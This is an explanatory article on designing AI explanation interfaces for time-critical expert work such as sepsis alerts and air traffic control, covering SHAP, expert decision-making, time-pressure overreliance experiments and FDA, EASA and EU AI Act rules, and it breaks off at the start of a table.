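# Fitting AI explanation interfaces into time-critical expert work

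## Explanation interfaces and time-critical expert work

AI decision support is software that gives an expert a prediction, alert or recommendation but leaves the decision to the expert. A hospital system may warn a nurse that a patient is likely to develop sepsis, which is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. An air traffic control tool may propose a new heading for an aircraft. Many of the models behind such tools are too complex for anyone to follow their calculations, so developers often add explanations. Explainable AI (XAI) methods produce these explanations, which show people why a model produced a given output or how it works in general. An explanation interface is the part of the display that presents them. Doctors, controllers and dispatchers read it in the middle of other work, when they have little time to decide.

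### Model, method and interface

People use the word "explanation" loosely and can easily mistake a fault in one part of the system for a fault in another. The model turns inputs, such as blood tests and vital signs, into an output. The explanation method then calculates what the output depended on. The interface determines how much of that result the expert sees, and where and when. In *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Kong, Xing and colleagues (2024) make a similar division by profession. Algorithm researchers work on the explainability of the model, data scientists turn the results into graphs, text or speech, and designers and cognitive scientists fit the presentation to a particular task.

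The distinction between a calculation and its display matters because the same calculation can appear as a bar chart that takes two clicks to open or as the words "lactate, breathing rate" beside the patient's name. If nurses never open the chart, a hospital can infer very little from that about the calculation.

### Kinds of explanation

In this invented example, a 67-year-old woman had bowel surgery two days ago. She is breathing 26 times a minute, and her blood lactate, which tends to rise when tissues get too little oxygen, is 3.1 mmol/L. A model estimates her risk of sepsis at 30%, compared with a ward average of 8%, and raises an alert. The table shows what her nurse might see next to the alert.

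| Kind of explanation | What it could look like for this patient | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Lactate +13 points, breathing rate +9 points | Why her lactate is high |
| Similar cases | Three earlier surgical patients with close readings, two of whom developed sepsis | Whether they resemble her in the ways that count |
| Counterfactual | "With a lactate of 1.8, no alert" | Whether anything would change for her if the lactate fell |
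| Highlighted image region | Colour over the lower right lung on her chest X-ray, if the model reads X-rays | What the model picked up in that region |
| Confidence | "30%, plausible range 18% to 44%" | Any reason for the figure |
| Written rationale | "Raised lactate and fast breathing after bowel surgery; consider a leak" | Whether the text matches the model's actual calculation |

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), a work on testing AI agents for British airspace, defines a counterfactual as the smallest change in conditions that would have led to a different decision. Unlike the other entries in the table, confidence contains no reason. It is included because it helps an expert decide how far to rely on the output, and because the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, counts monitoring output confidence as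 a contribution to explainability.

Feature attribution scores how much each input pushed the output up or down. The commonest method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced. Its scores add up. If φ₀ is the base value, usually the model's average output, and φ₁ to φₙ are the scores of the n inputs, then the prediction for one patient is

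f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

The scores are Shapley values, an idea from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Suppose the model reads only lactate and breathing rate. It outputs 8% with neither value known, 18% with lactate alone, 14% with breathing rate alone, and 30% with both. Lactate therefore adds 10 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, an average of 13. Breathing rate adds 6 or 12, an average of 9. Adding both averages to the initial 8% gives the final 30%. The full calculation covers every combination of inputs, more than a million for 20 inputs, so software often uses approximations or shortcuts for particular types of model.

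Lundberg and Lee proved that only this division satisfies three conditions together. The scores must add up to the prediction, an absent input must score zero, and an input's score must not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof does not specify what the model should output when an input is "not known". An analyst can fill in that input with values from patients in general or from patients who otherwise resemble this one, and this choice can change the scores even when the model and patient stay the same. The 13 points for lactate therefore depend partly on a setting that nurses will not see.

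Clinical papers usually draw SHAP scores as a waterfall plot, with one bar per input leading from the base value to the patient's prediction. A bar is red if the input raises the prediction and blue if it lowers it. *Development of interpretable machine learning models for predicting the probability of sepsis*, on intensive-care patients with scarred lungs, contains a plot for a low-risk patient that starts at 0.6211 and ends at 0.002. The absence of antibiotics was one of the inputs that lowered the predicted risk. This describes the model well but is close to useless for a doctor deciding whether to start antibiotics, because their absence may only reflect that nobody had suspected an infection yet. SHAP identifies contributions to the output and gives no causal explanation that a clinician could act on, a limit that *Interpretable machine learning for early prediction of sepsis-induced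 coagulopathy* states for its own plots.

### What makes a decision time-critical

A time-critical decision loses much of its value, or causes harm, if it misses a short time limit set by the situation. The time budget is how long the expert can spend on one decision, including reading any advice and explanation. This is often far shorter than the limit because other patients or aircraft also need attention.

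When an aircraft's collision avoidance system instructs the pilots to climb or descend, they must respond within seconds. Their understanding of the system therefore has to come from training. EASA calls this "latent explainability".

Emergency dispatchers have minutes to handle a call, during which they are also questioning the caller, typing and choosing whom to send. Air traffic controllers also have minutes to resolve a conflict, which means changing an aircraft's course or level before it comes too close to another. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting where the minimum separation is 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet. In one of its simulations, an AI agent marked a slower aircraft as a hazard because a faster one was gaining on it at 12 knots, and the controllers dismissed this as "basically nothing".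 At 12 knots, an aircraft needs 25 minutes to gain 5 miles, whereas two airliners meeting head-on at a combined 900 knots close the same distance in 20 seconds. The time available therefore varies widely within one job, and a designer cannot infer it from the job title.

Clinicians have only hours to treat sepsis. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) recommend giving antimicrobial drugs immediately, ideally within one hour of recognition, to patients with septic shock and to those with probable or definite sepsis without shock. When sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, they suggest a rapid investigation and, if the concern persists, antimicrobials within three hours of first suspecting sepsis. The society rates the certainty of evidence for these limits as very low, but clinicians still work to them. Air traffic flow planners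 who match tomorrow's flights to tomorrow's capacity, by contrast, have a day, so they can open an explanation, argue about it and run the plan again.

Under *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), some software is not regulated as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis of its recommendations. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails that condition because the agency thinks clinicians are unlikely to have the time. For example, the FDA still oversees a product that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance* (2026), noted that the agency still does not say when a decision counts as time-critical.

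EASA advises in its concept paper that users need concise explanations in more time-critical situations, but also that they neither need nor benefit from real-time explanations in a time-critical situation. These statements are slightly at odds, but both can hold if the first applies when users have minutes and the second when they have seconds, though neither passage gives a figure. EASA (2026) has since released a further issue of the paper, open for comment until 12 August 2026, that extends the guidance to more advanced automation.

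### How experts decide quickly

The best-known account of fast expert decisions comes from the psychologist Gary Klein, who began by interviewing fire commanders. His recognition-primed decision model, as Klein (2008) sets it out, has these steps:

1. The expert takes in the situation and matches it to a pattern from experience. If nothing fits, the expert looks for more information and tries again.
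2. The match brings four things with it: the cues that matter, expectations about what will happen next, plausible goals and a typical action.
3. If events violate the expectations, the expert reassesses the situation.
4. Otherwise the expert runs the typical action through in imagination. If it would work, the expert carries it out. If it would nearly work, the expert adapts it, and if it fails, the next most typical action gets the same test.

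The expert takes the first workable action without comparing it against other options, even if a better one exists. Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, recalls a firefighter who insisted that he never made decisions. When asked why he had taken his hose into a burning house, he said that spraying from outside would have driven the fire deeper in. He had weighed the type of fire, the structure and the distance to other buildings without noticing an alternative.

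In Klein's first study, of commanders with about 20 years of experience, around 80% of the decisions took less than a minute. The share of decisions that followed the model was generally between 80% and 90%. Those shares are based on commanders' memories of challenging incidents, and people can remember a decision as more orderly than it was. A separate test, which did not depend on such recollections, found that the first moves chess players thought of were much better than chance. This supports the part of the model most relevant here, that an expert's first idea is usually good enough to act on.

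An explanation therefore usually reaches someone who already has a hypothesis. Suppose the nurse has attributed the patient's fast breathing to pain from the operation. An explanation that lists breathing rate adds nothing, since she has already accounted for it. The lactate may be new information, because pain alone would not lead her to expect it, and experts reassess when something violates their expectations. But she may also explain it away. When Klein reviewed 25 poor decisions, lack of experience was by far the most common cause, but in some cases the decision maker had all the information and found a reason to discount each clue.

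People sometimes have no solution in mind when the AI offers one. An alert can arrive before anyone has looked at the patient, and a novice may have no familiar pattern to match to the case. When an expert does have a solution in mind, researchers call the degree to which the AI's solution matches it "strategic conformance."

### From noticing to sustained use

For an explanation to matter in practice, five things must happen. The nurse must notice it, which is far from certain on a crowded screen. She must open it, if it sits behind a click, and understand it in the time she has. Then she must use it, meaning that it has some bearing on what she does, even if it only confirms her plan. Finally, she and her colleagues must still be using it months later, after the training sessions and the project team have gone. Losses multiply across these steps. If four in five explanations get through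 each of the first four, only about 41% are used. A study that gives people an explanation and tests whether they understand it covers only the third step. Even an explanation that gets through all five may not improve decisions.

Trust, reliance and adoption also need separate definitions because surveys and trials often blur them. Trust is an attitude, which Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, defines as the expert's willingness to rely on AI predictions. Reliance is the act of following the advice in a particular case. Adoption is sustained use of a tool in real work, measured by behaviour rather than stated approval. People can use a tool without trusting it. Simkute describes a 1995 study of emergency dispatchers who were still checking a new automated dispatch system by hand six months after its introduction. She treats this as algorithm aversion, a systematic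 distrust of automated advice, but it may have been prudence, depending on how often the system was wrong.

Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. Much overreliance comes from automation bias, the tendency to lean too heavily on an automated system's suggestions. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, where the clinician follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, where the clinician fails to act because no prompt came. Explanations attached to alerts can help only with errors of commission, because if the model misses a septic patient, there is no alert to explain. The FDA also holds that automation bias grows when action is urgent. One countermeasure is cognitive forcing, which adds interface steps that make users think before they accept advice, such as recording their own decision before the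 AI's answer appears.

### The claim and its rivals

A workflow is the sequence of tasks, tools, roles and handovers through which work is done. The claim under examination is that experts adopt explanations that fit their existing workflow and ignore those that don't, however good the underlying method. The history of earlier decision aids gives some support to this claim. According to Klein, aids built on formal models of choice did not catch on in the field because people found them cumbersome and irrelevant to their work. One rival view is that experts need validation more than explanation, meaning evidence from trials, local testing or their own experience that the system performs well. Procter and colleagues' study of air traffic controllers gives some support to this view. The controllers found it helpful to see which aircraft an agent was taking into account, but they withheld trust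 when its control of the traffic fell short of professional standards, and they grew more negative as it repeated a mistake. These findings are preliminary and come from simulations that the controllers watched but did not run, so they concern trust and cannot establish what people would adopt. The other rival view is that the workflow itself is sometimes the problem. If a hospital alert goes to someone who has no authority to act on it, an explanation that fits the workflow leaves that problem in place, and the hospital would do better to change who receives the alert.

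## How time pressure changes the use of explanations

An expert in a hurry can skip an explanation, skim it or follow the advice without checking the reason. People tend to read explanations only when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort. Experiments with lay participants suggest that a deadline also changes which arrangement of advice and explanation works best. American and European regulators handle this problem quite differently.

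### An experiment with alien patients

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people recruited online to play doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien had a set of symptoms and its own "treatment plan", a list of rules linking symptoms to medicines. One alien had thirst, bloating, vomiting, a migraine and brain fog. Under its rules, brain fog produced low blood pressure, which together with thirst, bloating and migraine called for tranquillisers. Brain fog also led to broken bones, which together with thirst and vomiting called for vitamins. Both medicines were correct, but tranquillisers earned a full point because they accounted for four of the observed symptoms, while vitamins accounted for only three and earned half a point. Any other medicine earned nothing.

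The AI recommended a medicine and gave a reason, which was always an intermediate symptom such as low blood pressure. The reason shortened the work because participants could check just the two rules involved, but it didn't help them tell whether a better medicine existed. The researchers included half-right medicines partly to exploit this, since people could easily confirm that such a medicine was correct and stop there. Explanations of clinical alerts have the same limitation. A nurse can confirm that a patient's lactate is high without learning whether sepsis is the best explanation for it.

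The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a half-right one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, for an average score of 0.70. The researchers randomly assigned people to four conditions. One group worked without AI. A second saw the advice and its reason together with the puzzle. A third answered first, then saw the advice and could change the answer. The fourth got one of these three arrangements at random for each puzzle. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong or half-right recommendations on which the participant gave the same answer as the AI. This measure is broad because it also counts people who arrived at the half-right medicine on their own.

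Two on-screen timers created the time pressure. One counted down the session, and the other allowed 60 seconds per alien. The second timer turned orange with 10 seconds left and red at zero, then ran into negative numbers. Participants who answered before seeing the advice got another 20 seconds to reconsider once it appeared. Participants could run over the limit, but they were told to treat as many aliens as possible, and the best performer in each condition earned a $3 bonus.

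In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the timers. Overreliance on advice shown first rose only from 0.51 to 0.56 under pressure, which could easily have been chance. But people who had worked against the clock kept hurrying in later untimed blocks, so those blocks were not a clean comparison. The second experiment therefore gave 316 new participants a single 20-minute session, either timed or untimed throughout.

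| Condition | Accuracy, untimed | Accuracy, timed | Seconds per puzzle, untimed | Seconds per puzzle, timed | Overreliance, untimed | Overreliance, timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Random mix | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Without timers, the three groups with AI did not differ reliably on any measure. With timers, people who saw the advice first finished each puzzle 14 seconds sooner than people who answered first, with similar accuracy, but they followed more of the flawed recommendations. Their overreliance rose from 0.41 without timers to 0.59 with them, and the statistical evidence for this rise is fairly strong (p = 0.008). The evidence that they overrelied more than the answer-first group, which scored 0.44 with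 timers, is weaker (p = 0.04).

### What the saved seconds cost

Accuracy hardly changed despite the large difference in overreliance, mostly because the advice was flawed on only about 40 puzzles in 100. Following 59% of the flawed recommendations instead of 44% therefore affects about 6 puzzles in 100. On some of those, participants who followed the advice still got half a point, and those who rejected it did not always find a better answer. An average score hides these errors, but a hospital would want to know which patients were affected.

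The value of the saved time depends on what people can do with it. In 20 minutes, someone who takes 41 seconds a puzzle gets through about 29 aliens and collects roughly 22 points, while someone who takes 55 seconds gets through about 22 aliens and collects roughly 17 points. Swaroop and colleagues therefore judged that showing advice first gave the better trade-off under pressure. But by the same arithmetic, the faster person also follows about seven flawed recommendations in the session, compared with about four for the slower person. A dispatcher with a queue of callers might accept that trade-off, but a nurse with an hour to act on one deteriorating patient gains almost nothing from saving 14 seconds and has more to lose from following a flawed recommendation.

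Under time pressure, people did worst without any AI. Unaided participants' average accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.51, while the accuracy of those who saw AI advice first fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, slightly above the AI's own 0.70. Both groups took about the same time.

That average combines two different groups, which the researchers separated by splitting participants in half according to how often they followed flawed advice. Under pressure, the less reliant half scored higher than both the unaided participants and the AI alone. The more reliant half beat the unaided participants but did not reliably beat the AI, so they added little as a check on it. Some of this difference comes from how the halves were defined, because people who reject bad advice will usually score better. To address this, the researchers grouped people by their reliance in the first ten minutes and compared their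 scores in the second ten, and the pattern largely held.

Seeing the advice before answering also affected the two halves differently. On hard puzzles in the timed mixed group, the overreliant half scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. The other half scored about the same either way and lost time by answering first. This was an exploratory analysis of small subgroups, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but it suggests that a single layout wastes some people's time or leaves others unprotected against overreliance. Personality questionnaires predicted overreliance only weakly, whereas behaviour early in the session predicted it well, so an adaptive system would have to learn from how each person used it.

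Without time pressure, participants in the mixed group, who saw advice first only some of the time, overrelied on it more than participants who always saw it first. Earlier researchers had called this a scarcity effect, and it is relevant to interfaces that offer advice only occasionally. The effect disappeared under time pressure, probably because time pressure had already increased overreliance.

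### Making people decide first

Answering before seeing the advice is a form of cognitive forcing. Swaroop and colleagues recount that Buçinca and colleagues introduced the idea to AI-assisted decisions in 2021 and found that it reduced overreliance. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. Other versions hide the advice until the user clicks for it, or show it after a short delay.

A plausible reason for the benefit is anchoring. People tend to start from the first answer they consider and adjust away from it with effort, and under time pressure they stop adjusting sooner. Requiring people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's recommendation makes their own answer the anchor instead of the AI's.

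Cognitive forcing slowed the timed puzzle-solvers by a third. It may not always add time. In another study, reviewed by Swaroop and colleagues, Fogliato and colleagues found no difference in time between judging before seeing the AI's advice and judging after. The delay probably depends largely on whether the person would have formed a judgement anyway. A controller who has already picked a heading loses little time by entering it before the software's proposal appears. A nurse who receives an alert about a patient she has not yet examined would have to make an assessment from scratch, and she may not have time for that.

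Fogliato and colleagues' work also suggests that experts may pay less attention to a recommendation after spending effort on an unaided decision. They may then ignore correct advice, so an interface that reduces overreliance in this way may cause underreliance.

Cao and colleagues (2023) applied time pressure at different points in decisions where people answered before seeing the AI's advice. According to Swaroop and colleagues, giving people less time to form their initial answer did not consistently make them rely more on the AI. Giving them less time to reconsider after seeing its advice usually made them rely on it less, although the effects varied with the task. Together with the puzzle results, this suggests that hurried people stay near the first answer they had, whether it was the AI's or their own. The puzzle results don't fit this pattern perfectly, because overreliance also rose,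 from 0.36 to 0.44, when puzzle-solvers who answered first were timed. Still, a designer who asks experts to decide first should protect the few seconds after the advice appears, so that the explanation arrives while they can still change their answer.

### Explanations under a deadline, and under workload

The alien puzzles always paired a recommendation with a reason, so they cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. Haduong and Smith (2024) tested the two separately in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They had 302 online workers judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people do little better than chance. Each participant gave an answer, saw the AI's verdict and could then revise. One group saw only the verdict. A second also saw words highlighted by LIME, a feature attribution method. A third read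 a short rationale written by ChatGPT. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them.

Participants earned 50 cents for each correct answer. In one condition they also lost 80 cents for each mistake, and in another they had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the bonus. Haduong and Smith separately measured how well participants switched to the AI's answer when it was right and theirs was wrong, and how well they kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong.

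The written rationales raised accuracy above that of both other groups. Under the deadline, however, people who had them became significantly worse at both keeping a correct answer and switching to correct advice. The group with highlighted words also got worse at both. The threat of losing money had mixed effects. Across the experiment, a statistical model linked both pressure and explanations to more overreliance, meaning a weaker ability to keep a correct answer. Neither had a clear effect on switching to correct advice.

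Haduong and Smith attribute the effect to rushing. People took 20 seconds on average with the deadline and 30 without it, although the deadline allowed 30. Part of the drop occurred because the deadline cut off the slowest answers, but some participants probably hurried more than they needed to. ChatGPT wrote the rationales to justify whichever label it was given, and could have defended the opposite label just as easily. Because the rationales were persuasive text with no link to the classifier's calculation, we can learn little from the experiment about how well a faithful explanation would work under time pressure.

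Experts often lack time even without a visible timer, because several tasks compete for their attention. Alami's 2024 University of Virginia dissertation, *Improving Explainable AI (XAI) Integration in High-Stakes Environments*, studied this problem with healthcare and military work in mind, using an observational case study and two controlled experiments. High workload and low task priority both impaired people's performance and their proper use of explanations. For example, an alert may be urgent for the patient but concern the fourth task on a nurse's list, so its explanation competes with the first three tasks for attention.

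Alami also found that training reduced blind reliance on the AI. Training built around real-time explanations worked as well as conventional guided training, both for performance and for matching trust to the system's quality. Explanations can therefore help during training, when experts have time to read them. Experts who have already studied many alerts and the reasons for them may need only a glance at a new one in an emergency.

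### From puzzles to expert work

Experiments with lay people have strengths that hospital studies seldom have. The researchers knew the right answer to every puzzle, controlled how often the AI failed, and could assign people to layouts at random. Because of the random assignment, the order of advice and the presence of a clock probably caused the differences they saw. The mechanism, that people short of time adjust less from whatever they see first, is general enough to apply to professionals too.

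The sizes of the effects may not carry over to expert work. All the information needed to solve an alien puzzle was on the screen, whereas a clinician brings years of knowledge and can look at the patient. Participants also had to reason through unfamiliar rules, which may have made them think carefully even without being forced to. That could explain why answering first made so little difference in the untimed group. Klein's fire commanders, by contrast, usually had a workable action in mind within a minute. For them, deciding first could add less than 14 seconds, but it could also protect them less, because they would already have an anchor of their own.

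The reasons were also unusually easy to check. A participant could trace low blood pressure through two rules and be certain that the medicine was correct, which nobody can do with a bar showing that lactate contributed 13 points to a sepsis score. If reasons that people can verify in seconds did not prevent overreliance under time pressure, reasons they cannot verify seem unlikely to do better, though these experiments did not compare the two directly.

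Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that experts behave much like online participants, but say they do not know whether this holds under time pressure. More time would not necessarily solve the problem. In a clinical annotation study they describe, people spent longer on items the AI got wrong, but were still less accurate on those than on items it got right. They may have sensed that something was wrong without working out what. How much professionals overrely on AI in realistic cases is a separate question that requires trials with professionals.

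### The FDA's answer: too little time to review

Independent review is the last of four criteria that clinical decision support must meet to escape American medical device regulation. To make such a review possible, the FDA's guidance of 29 January 2026 recommends that developers provide:

- the intended user and the intended patients;
- the inputs, their relevance and the quality of data they require;
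- a plain account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies;
- information on the individual patient, including missing or unexpected values.

The agency also wants the information most relevant to the decision to come first, with further detail available as appropriate, and it warns against overload. This is in effect a rough specification for an explanation interface, and it includes a good deal of validation evidence. According to one view that competes with the workflow claim, experts need that evidence most. A clinician could read much of it before the first patient arrives.

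Software intended for time-critical decisions cannot qualify for the exemption, because it fails the fourth criterion however good its explanations are. It remains a medical device and must meet the requirements for devices, which may include FDA clearance or approval before sale. Hospitals can still buy and use such software, and developers can still add explanations to it.

Under the guidance, software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm is a device. This would include the alert for the surgical patient in the invented example. Software that uses a radiologist's findings to indicate whether a stroke patient should go to a major stroke centre is also a device. But software that lists treatment options for kidney failure from practice guidelines can qualify for exemption, because the clinician has time to study the guidelines.

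The boundary between the two groups is hard to locate. The 24-hour cardiovascular prediction is in the regulated group, while an estimate of mortality 90 days after a lung transplant can be in the other. One example makes the boundary less clear because it classes software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as supporting time-critical decisions but gives no time horizon.

The FDA's reasoning has also changed. Covington explains that the 2022 guidance placed the limit on urgent software under the third criterion, which concerns whether software offers recommendations or directives. Critics objected that the law contained no such limit. The FDA moved it to the fourth criterion on 6 January 2026 and removed leftover wording three weeks later. Several examples still cite both criteria, with a directive output and urgency as joint reasons, so developers cannot always tell which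 one decided the outcome. Developers may propose another way of meeting the law.

The FDA cites a single 2004 conference paper for its statement that automation bias grows with urgency. The puzzle experiment offers newer support for this claim. It also suggests that the ability to review advice shrinks gradually under pressure, since even timed participants scored slightly above the AI alone. A legal category needs a cutoff, but the FDA bases it on the software's intended use, while the time the nurse has varies from one alert to the next.

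### EASA's answer: fit the explanation to the moment

EASA treats shortage of time as a problem for the designer to solve. Its 2024 concept paper breaks explainability for users into five attributes: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction (amount of detail), timeliness and validity. The paper derives numbered objectives from these attributes for anyone seeking approval of a system. The objectives most directly related to time are below.

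| Objective | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Establish, for each relevant output, what need there is for an explanation |
| EXP-12 | Make the explanation usable for judging whether the decision or action is appropriate |
| EXP-13 | Set the level of detail by the task, the situation, the user's expertise and general trust in the system |
| EXP-14 | Let users adjust the level of detail, where the system allows customisation |
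| EXP-15 | Decide when the explanation becomes available, given the urgency, the user's needs and the effect on operations |
| EXP-16 | Let users request an explanation, or more detail, when they need it |

EASA distinguishes between explanations given before, during and after an action. If a system can lower an aircraft's landing gear, the crew should know before it does so, because the extra drag changes how the aircraft flies and a surprise could make them lose track of the situation. Strategic information with long-term consequences can come during the action. Explanations can wait until afterwards when the situation is urgent or when the user asks for them later. These rules can conflict, because EASA places short-term tactical information before the action, yet tactical decisions are often the most urgent. The paper gives no figures in seconds to resolve such conflicts, so each developer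 has to justify its own choice.

EASA acknowledges that long explanations take effort to process and can slow people down in a critical situation, while very short ones may leave them without a proper understanding. A developer can fix the level of detail in advance, let users set it beforehand, or build a system that adapts to circumstances within defined limits. Swaroop and colleagues favour some kind of adaptation, as does Alami, but it carries a risk in a cockpit or control room, where a display that rearranges itself when things go wrong gives people one more change to keep up with.

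EXP-13's use of trust is more doubtful. EASA reasons that people who trust a system may accept less detailed explanations, while those who distrust it may want more. This seems right as a description, but a design rule based on it could remove detail for the people who most need to check the advice. In the puzzle experiment, the overreliant half of participants did better on hard cases when the interface slowed them down.

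These objectives are not yet law, and the existing rules that could support them differ between professions. Certification rules for cockpit design in large aeroplanes already cover usability and crew error, and EASA considers them sufficient for the simplest AI tools. Air traffic management has no equivalent, according to the concept paper. European rules require a safety assessment of equipment changes, including their effects on people, but do not require developers to build human factors into the design. Designers of explanation interfaces therefore have fewer existing rules to build on for controllers than for pilots.

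In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which sets out general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Public comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal is meant to apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation.

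### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers many sectors and places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or stop the system. Neither article specifies how long any of this may take. A display could therefore contain everything a supervisor needs to interpret an output but take too long for a dispatcher to use during a call.

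The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and adopted on 8 July, amended the Act and moved the dates for these duties, partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for dispatch or triage emergency patients. For AI embedded in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, ties this second date to Section A of Annex I, where the original Act listed medical devices. Civil aviation is in Section B, where the Act applies mainly through the sector's own rules, which EASA drafts.

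Developers also lack most of the standards that would help them comply. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Until those appear, a company designing an explanation for dispatchers has to work from the general wording of Articles 13 and 14.

Two smaller changes in the July regulation also affect explanation interfaces. The first narrows the definition of "safety component", a term that helps determine whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. A system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, but not if it only assists users or improves efficiency. Decision support can be a borderline case, and, as with the FDA, its classification depends largely on the developer's stated purpose.

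The second change concerns training. The original Act required organisations to ensure that staff understood AI sufficiently, but they now have to take measures to support the development of that understanding. This change may matter more than the transparency rules for experts who must act within seconds and so depend on what they learned in training.

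## The effort of understanding an explanation

An expert who has time to read an explanation may still skip it, because reading takes effort and the AI is usually right anyway. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh this effort against the expected benefit, mostly without being aware of it. They can rely on the AI with almost no effort, or they can solve the task alone or check the AI's answer. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

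The researchers suspect that many earlier experiments found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. In one, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI explained its answer by breaking the meal down into ingredients. To check the breakdown, a participant had to estimate the calories in each ingredient and add them up, which is no easier than estimating the whole meal.

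### Five studies with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited 731 people online and asked them to find the correct exit from mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and the route went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The mazes measured 10 by 10 squares (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) or 50 by 50 (hard).

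The first four studies varied the explanation, the difficulty and the reward. The estimates below are coefficients from statistical models, so they show the direction and rough relative size of the effects, but not percentage points. If the interval includes zero, there was no clear effect. Some participants count towards more than one study.

| What changed | Participants | Maze | Drop in overreliance (95% interval) |
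|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted route instead of no explanation | 340 | Easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| | | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| | | Hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Highlighted route instead of written directions | 340 | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| | | Hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Route that stops at the wall instead of no explanation | 286 | Hard | 3.34 (1.31 to 5.36) |
| Bonus of 50 cents per maze instead of 1 cent | 114 | Hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

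The highlighted route clearly helped only in the hard mazes, which took a lot of work to solve alone. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information, but people who got them overrelied about as much as those who got no explanation. In the most extreme version, the part of the route beyond the wall turned blue, and none of the 15 people who saw this followed the AI when it was wrong.

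The bonus study also repeated the comparison between a highlighted route and no explanation. The coefficient for the highlighted route (2.47) was more than twice the one for the fifty-fold bonus (0.93), so making the check easier seems to have had a larger effect than raising the reward for being right.

In the fifth study, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for solving one with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the lower offer until each participant was about equally willing to take either option. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more credits (about 2 cents) for a highlighted route than for written directions.

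These results fit the cost-benefit account, but some of them have a simpler interpretation. Someone who sees a blue line cross a wall can tell that the AI is wrong without weighing costs and benefits. The fifth study is better evidence that people do weigh them, because participants paid for the easier check before they knew whether the AI was right.

The results are harder to apply to hospitals because every error was visible in the explanation and a mistake cost a participant only cents. Vasconcelos and colleagues also point out that SHAP scores, which they did not test, give users only a rough understanding of the output and don't necessarily show whether it is right.

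### When reading pays

An inequality can illustrate the account. It does not come from Vasconcelos and colleagues, and the numbers are invented. For someone who would otherwise follow the advice, reading the explanation pays if

q·d·L − (1 − q)·f·L > t

where

- q is the chance that the AI is wrong;
- d is the chance that the explanation reveals the error;
- f is the chance that the explanation makes the expert reject correct advice;
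- L is the loss from a wrong decision, measured as the number of seconds the expert would give up to avoid it;
- t is the reading time in seconds.

Suppose the AI is wrong one time in ten (q = 0.1), and a wrong decision is as bad as losing ten minutes (L = 600 seconds). The explanation reveals three errors in ten (d = 0.3) but leads the expert to reject correct advice one time in fifty (f = 0.02). Catching errors then saves 0.1 × 0.3 × 600 = 18 seconds per case, and rejecting correct advice loses 0.9 × 0.02 × 600 = 10.8 seconds. The net gain is 7.2 seconds, so the explanation is worthwhile only if the expert can read it in less time than that.

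| Change to the example | Gain from reading, before subtracting reading time |
|---|---|
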